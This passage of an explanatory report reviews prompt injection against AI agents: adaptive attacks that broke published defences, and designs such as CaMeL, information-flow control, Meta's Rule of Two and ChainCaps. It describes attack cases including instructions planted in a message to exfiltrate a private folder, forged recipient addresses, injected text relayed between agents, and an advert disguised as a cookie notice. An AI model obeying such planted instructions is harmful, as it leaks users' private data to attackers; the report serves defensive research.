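Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested this on 12 published defences. Most had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers attacked each one with methods that used its responses to improve the next attempt, and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. No defence held up, and the success rate was above 90% for most. Two of the 12 mainly protect against users who try to get forbidden answers, but the results for prompt injection were just as bad:

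| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
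| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

With fixed attacks, the rate had been 2% for MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% for the first two. Microsoft uses spotlighting in its own products but combines it with classifiers and other measures, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

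Many of the texts that beat the classifiers looked like ordinary office rules, so a classifier that blocked them would also have blocked a lot of real office rules. Adding more classifiers didn't solve the problem. If two classifiers each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would get past both, but an attacker who tests against both looks for texts that both miss.

These attackers had advantages that many real attackers lack. They had plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks on classifiers could use each classifier's confidence score. The study was meant to test whether the defences could be broken, not what resources that would take. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers.

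The paper describes one kind of training with a better record, in which the developer generates new attacks throughout the training. This method made image classifiers robust, at least against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red follows the same idea, so the failure of MetaSecAlign doesn't show that Astra's training must fail too. In the 2025 study, people collectively succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. GPT-Red's results suggest that automated attackers have since caught up with people, which should make them more useful for training.

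A case from the summer of 2026 shows that the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks has not closed. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode, which asks the user for fewer approvals. Anthropic had not seen the 72 attack scenarios beforehand, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved.

The 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. If all the attempts were independent, the result would suggest a true success rate below about 0.4%. But if an attack tends either to work or to fail every time, the runs amount to only 72 tests, and attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

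On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and two other versions in three and four of five. The results show that a skilled person could find an attack that the 72 scenarios had missed, but the samples are tiny, and Rehberger doesn't present them as a general success rate. Willison (2026) adds that in a few cases auto mode stopped the agent from halting the harmful code.

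### A hundred attempts at 1.5%

With the improved safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.5 in the browser succeeded 1.4% of the time. At a rate of 1.5%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

Measured results are usually lower than this formula predicts:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
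| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Gray Swan's benchmark may have changed between the Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 tests.

The formula gives the wrong answer because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance per attempt in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average rate is 5%, so the formula predicts a success rate of over 99% for 100 attempts. The measured rate is 10%, because the attacker succeeds almost immediately in one scenario and never in the rest. A user whose agent works in the vulnerable scenario is still almost certain to be compromised.

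Failed attempts can give an attacker away. Suppose that every failed attempt has a 10% chance of triggering an alert, and that the defender then blocks the attacker for good. At 1.5% per attempt, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is:

0.015 / (0.015 + 0.985 × 0.10) ≈ 13%

So a detector that misses nine failed attempts in ten could still reduce the danger from 78% to 13%. This works only if the defender can recognise the same attacker the next time, and someone who opens a new GitHub account for each issue may avoid being recognised. An attacker can also plant one web page and wait for 100 users' agents to read it. Each user's software records a single attempt, so nobody notices the series unless a company compares alerts across its customers.

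### Whether the problem can be solved

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning about fixes inside the model. According to SuperAlign, the agency's reason is that current models can't reliably separate data from instructions.

The progress since then doesn't refute either statement. Astra's training made failures much rarer without giving the model a separate channel for instructions, and no test can show that every possible text is harmless. Further training is still useful, because an attacker who once needed a few attempts may now need hundreds, and many will give up or get caught.

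The acceptable failure rate depends on how many attacks arrive and what each one can do. If attackers planted 100,000 instructions as strong as those in OpenAI's tests where Astra's agents would read them, a failure rate of 0.21% would let about 210 through. A company might accept that many spoiled summaries, but it could not accept that many unauthorised payments.

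## Designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

A company that can't accept a single unauthorised payment has to assume that its model will sometimes be deceived, and build the surrounding software so that a deceived model still can't pay anyone. Sandboxing limits the files and connections a server can use. Other designs restrict the agent's tool calls by controlling which text can influence a call and where its data can go.

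### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues published one such design, Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), in 2025. Several later papers extend or test it. CaMeL combines two language models with an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "send the meeting notes to the address in Bob's message". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe CaMeL's steps, which for this request would be:

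1. The first model, the planner, receives the user's request and writes a short program. It never receives Bob's message.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives that text to the second model, the reader. The reader has no tools and returns only the kind of value the program asked for, in this case an email address.
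4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the arguments and their records and then allows or refuses the call.

The planner's program might look like this:

```
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
message = latest_message("Bob")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", message)
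send_email(address, notes)
```

### What Bob's message can and can't change

Suppose Bob's message also contains an instruction for AI assistants to attach everything in the user's private folder. In CaMeL, only the reader receives this instruction. Even a completely deceived reader can't open the folder, and no line of the program opens it, so the attack fails whether or not anyone recognises it.

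Separating the two models protects the choice of actions, but not the values used in them. If the message gives an attacker's address as Bob's new one, even a reader that works perfectly will return that address. The program then runs as planned and sends the notes to the attacker.

The policy therefore has to check the recipient. One rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids sending a direct message to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. A similar rule for email would block the attacker's address, but it would also block Bob's real one, because both come from the message. The user would then have to approve the call or type the address.

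A second kind of rule checks whether the recipient may read the data. If the file system records that Ann, Bob and Chen have access to the notes, the interpreter can allow the notes to be sent to Bob's known address and refuse any other. This completes the task safely as long as the record is correct.

### Following data through a task

Keeping such records and checking them before each action is called information-flow control. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how it works for agents. If the agent makes a new value *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* counts as trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted. The people who may read *z* are those who may read both:

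*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

If Ann, Bob and Chen may read the notes but only Ann and Chen may read the salary table, a summary of both may go only to Ann and Chen. Data *d* may be sent only if every recipient is in *R*(*d*), the set of people allowed to read it. Rewording the salaries doesn't change this set, because it depends on where the text came from.

The interpreter has to follow every influence on a value, and some are easy to miss. Suppose a program sets an answer to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an untrusted message contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the answer stays "no", and the interpreter may still label it trusted even though it depended on the message. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's interpreter can make this mistake and that their extension inherits the problem.

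CaMeL also trusts the tools and their descriptions. A poisoned tool description would reach the planner directly, and no policy would stop a server like postmark-mcp from copying an email after a legitimate call.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings covering office work, Slack, banking and travel. It also has 35 attacker goals, and it plants the attacker's instructions in the material the agent reads.

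Peters-Gill and colleagues divided each setting's tools among several cooperating agents. This made little difference to how many tasks the agents completed without a defence, about 68% on average either way. The researchers then tested every pairing of a task with an attacker's goal from the same setting, 949 for each model:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence or attack | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, CaMeL |
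|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Average | about 68% | 12.9% | 0.2% |

One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also co-wrote the original CaMeL paper. The researchers ran CaMeL with no policies, so the results show only what separating planning from reading achieves and aren't evidence that CaMeL stops false addresses.

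No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, which shows that AgentDojo's fixed attacks are ones that some recent models now resist too easily. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports the same problem, with no successful attacks on a selection of AgentDojo-style cases without a defence. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but agents with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of their tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to clean the text the agent reads, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 90% of their tasks.

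These percentages are weak evidence that PromptArmor offers the better trade-off, because they are all consistent with a test of only 40 cases, in which CaMeL would have failed once and PromptArmor three times. The attacks also weren't adapted to each defence, which usually makes filters look more effective than they are. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt, and found that some designs that restrict the agent's actions still give real protection.

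*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing design, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the competing design. The SecureClaw team adapted CaMeL's published code to fit their test, which may have lowered the number of tasks it completed.

### What CaMeL costs

**The planner writes the program before the agent reads any data.** If a user says "do whatever Bob's message asks", the planner can't write the program, because the steps are in a message it isn't allowed to read. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failed tasks to this kind of problem. In some, the agent needed one tool's result to know that it had to use another tool. In others, an agent couldn't get data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued as if the dates were correct.

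CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A better model can write a plan with branches for more of the possible outcomes, but no plan can cover an arbitrary list of instructions in advance. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed most often on requests that let the text determine the action, so the tasks CaMeL handles worst are also the ones that most need protection.

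Microsoft's FIDES, which is also based on information-flow control, offers a compromise. Its planner can read untrusted text, but its context then counts as untrusted, and the planner can't take consequential actions without a person's approval.

Developers have to write a policy for each tool that sends data or changes something, specifying which arguments must come from a trusted source and who may receive which data. They also have to document the format of each tool's results, because the planner writes code to process those results before it has seen any.

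**CaMeL makes an extra model call for each extraction.** Kolluri and colleagues note that designs of this kind use more tokens than filters or training. If a policy refuses a call near the end of a long program, the work before it may be wasted. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou and colleagues reduce this waste by checking the program before it runs. For example, if a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, their software can reject a program that has no approval step and return it to the planner for repair. The check must cover every path a loop might take, so it can also reject a safe program.

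### Fixed plans

A simpler defence is to decide which tools a task may use and refuse any other call. An agent limited to reading the notes, reading Bob's message and sending one email couldn't open the private folder. But if the model that reads the message also writes the email, the message can influence the email's recipient and all of its text, whereas in CaMeL's program it can influence only the address.

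Progent restricts an agent's tool calls in a similar way but still lets the model choose which calls to make. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but adaptive attacks weakened all of them except Progent. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, twice as many as CaMeL, although at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded against it.

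### Separate agents for reading and acting

A developer might let one agent read untrusted text and another make the tool calls. Willison proposed a design like this in 2023, and CaMeL builds on it. The separation works only if the acting agent never receives the reading agent's words as instructions. If the acting agent reads a summary written by the reading agent, that summary can contain planted instructions.

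Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague, Julie, on Slack:

1. A database agent fetched the applicants' records, which contained planted instructions.
2. A coordinating agent had the records summarised, without its own planner reading them.
3. It put the summary into a sentence that asked a third agent to send it to Julie.
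4. The third agent's planner treated the whole sentence as its user's request, and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in their AgentDojo tests worked like this. To prevent them, the researchers split each request between agents into two parts. One contains instructions for the next planner to read, and the other contains data that the planner can pass to tools but not read. The interpreter blocks any tool's output from the instruction part. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models, and task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

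A reader can also be safe if its answers are very limited. If it can only label an email "invoice", "complaint" or "other", an attacker can cause a wrong label but can't put a new instruction in the label.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule that developers can apply without building an interpreter. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

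- **A:** it processes untrusted input
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

This resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but the third property also covers harmful changes, such as deleting files. An agent that needs all three properties should be subject to human approval or another reliable check.

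The request about Bob's message needs all three, because the agent reads a message, opens private notes and sends an email. The developer can remove any one of them. The agent could read messages only from trusted senders, work without access to private files, or send email only to approved recipients or after the user has checked the draft. Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration partway through a task. It could research on the web without access to private data, and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

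The rule is simple, but it can be hard to tell whether an agent has a given property. For example, a message from a trusted colleague may quote a stranger or come from a stolen account. The rule also treats an agent with one harmless piece of private data much like an agent with the whole company's data, so it is better suited to a first review of a design than to decisions about individual tool calls. Meta presents it as a supplement to giving each agent as few permissions as possible, and warns that a design that follows the rule can still fail if the user blindly confirms a request.

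### Permissions that shrink

ChainCaps makes a decision for each call and works with existing agents. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. It gives every value a budget, which is the set of places the value may still go. When a tool combines several values, the budget of the result is

*B*(*y*) = *P*(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

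Here *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the inputs, *y* is the result, and *P*(*t*) is the largest set of permissions that tool *t* may pass on. Since the program only takes intersections, a value can lose permissions but never gain them.

Suppose an agent summarises a salary spreadsheet together with public news. The news may go anywhere, but the salaries may appear only on the user's screen. ChainCaps therefore allows the summary to appear on the screen but blocks any attempt to send it to a website. With a suitable budget for private repositories, ChainCaps could also have stopped the leak through a public GitHub issue.

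ChainCaps cannot trace a call to the specific part of the model's context that led to it, so it treats every call as if it depended on the whole context. After the agent has read one salary, ChainCaps may block an unrelated message to an outside recipient. On a set of difficult harmless tasks, clearing the budget between tasks reduced false alarms from 45% to 20%.

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks of their own design, with five models. The attack success rate fell from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. The checks added about 0.13 milliseconds to a typical call. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used commands or scripts that moved data where the program couldn't track it.

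These results depend on manifests, the files that list what each tool reads, what it can do and where its output may go. The researchers compared manifests of different quality:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The percentages in the first column are consistent with a test of only 11 attacks, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop is large enough to matter. A company that installs ChainCaps and fills in the manifests carelessly could get little protection and an agent that fails at half its tasks. CaMeL's policies probably carry the same risk, since they also depend on correct descriptions of the tools.

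### What a person needs to see before approving

All these designs rely on human approval when the rules don't settle a case. For Bob's message, the user needs to see the full address, the file name, and a note that the address came from today's message and doesn't match the one in their contacts. A prompt with only the text "Allow send_email?" doesn't give them enough information to decide.

Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval requests show where data came from and how far the system trusts it. The software should take these facts from its own records rather than from the model's explanation, because an attacker who has influenced the model can also influence that explanation. An agent with information-flow control already has these records, while an ordinary agent would have to guess.

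Such an agent also has to ask less often, because it can skip the question whenever a call satisfies the policy. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made these designs look worse than they are. The studies reported losses of up to 30% in completed AgentDojo tasks, but they compared a protected agent that never asked for help with an unprotected one that acted as if a person had approved everything. With the same requirement for approval, the order reverses. These are their results for OpenAI's o3-mini:

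| Agent | Tasks completed without asking anyone |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 24.3% |
| Adds information-flow control | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the researchers' own extension of FIDES, tells the planner about the policies so that it can look for a plan that satisfies them. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a text instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten calls. But the user has to read the whole email carefully, because any instruction they miss then counts as trusted. The researchers report that no attack succeeded, but they assumed that the user would stop every malicious call.

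### Approval fatigue

That assumption is doubtful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

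Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the calls, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was replacing permission requests with its classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But Anthropic reports that 62% of real users have at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox as the safe way to avoid the interruptions, but says it takes effort to maintain because each new ability needs configuring.

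In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on several plans. Auto mode can still make mistakes, as Rehberger's attacks on it showed, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems. A classifier is probably more accurate than a tired person reviewing the fiftieth routine command, but it doesn't provide the firm guarantee that a rule limiting who can receive a file does.

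People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of requests. They may be rejecting bad engineering rather than spotting attacks, but they must at least be reading the plans. Reviewing plans suits designs like CaMeL, where the whole program is written before the agent reads anything from an attacker. A user could check four lines once instead of approving each call.

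### Agents that read the screen

CaMeL is a poor fit for an agent that works from screenshots, because the planner can't look at the screen to decide where to click next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write a program in advance with branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. A second model then looks at the screen, identifies which case applies and locates the buttons. The average program had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

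An attacker can no longer add a step to the program but can still influence which branch it takes. In one of the researchers' attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. A policy is little help here, because a click at a given point on the screen might close a notice or buy something. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the second model's answers against the page's code or with another model, but found attacks that could mislead each check.

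Browser agents that read a page's structure are easier to protect. On simulated Reddit and GitLab pages, Prudentia hid all user-written text from its planner but let the planner read the sites' own buttons and fields. In tests on four models, attacks diverted an unprotected agent 14.6% to 61.1% of the time but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the hidden text to decide what to do.

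When a user uploads an image with a request, someone else may have made the image, and it may contain things the user can't see. A CaMeL-style agent should therefore send the image to the reader, as it does with Bob's message, and give the planner only the user's typed words.

### When the command itself is in doubt

CaMeL trusts the user's request, which can be a mistake when the agent listens through a microphone. If a recording contains an attacker's hidden voice as well as the user's, the planner may write the attacker's instruction into the program, and the interpreter would then carry it out as if the user had asked for it. A podcast or a recorded meeting can go to the reader model as untrusted data, but a live command has to reach the planner in some form.

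The checks on individual calls still work, because they don't depend on who gave the order. If a phone is allowed to share its location only with the user's contacts, a hidden voice command can't make it send the location to a stranger. Under the Rule of Two, a developer could treat a microphone in a shared room as untrusted input and require approval whenever the agent also has private data and can send it out.

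The approval then has to come through something other than the microphone. A phone can show the plan on its screen and wait for a tap. A smart speaker without a screen could read the plan aloud and ask for a spoken yes, but the attacker's loudspeaker could play the yes too.
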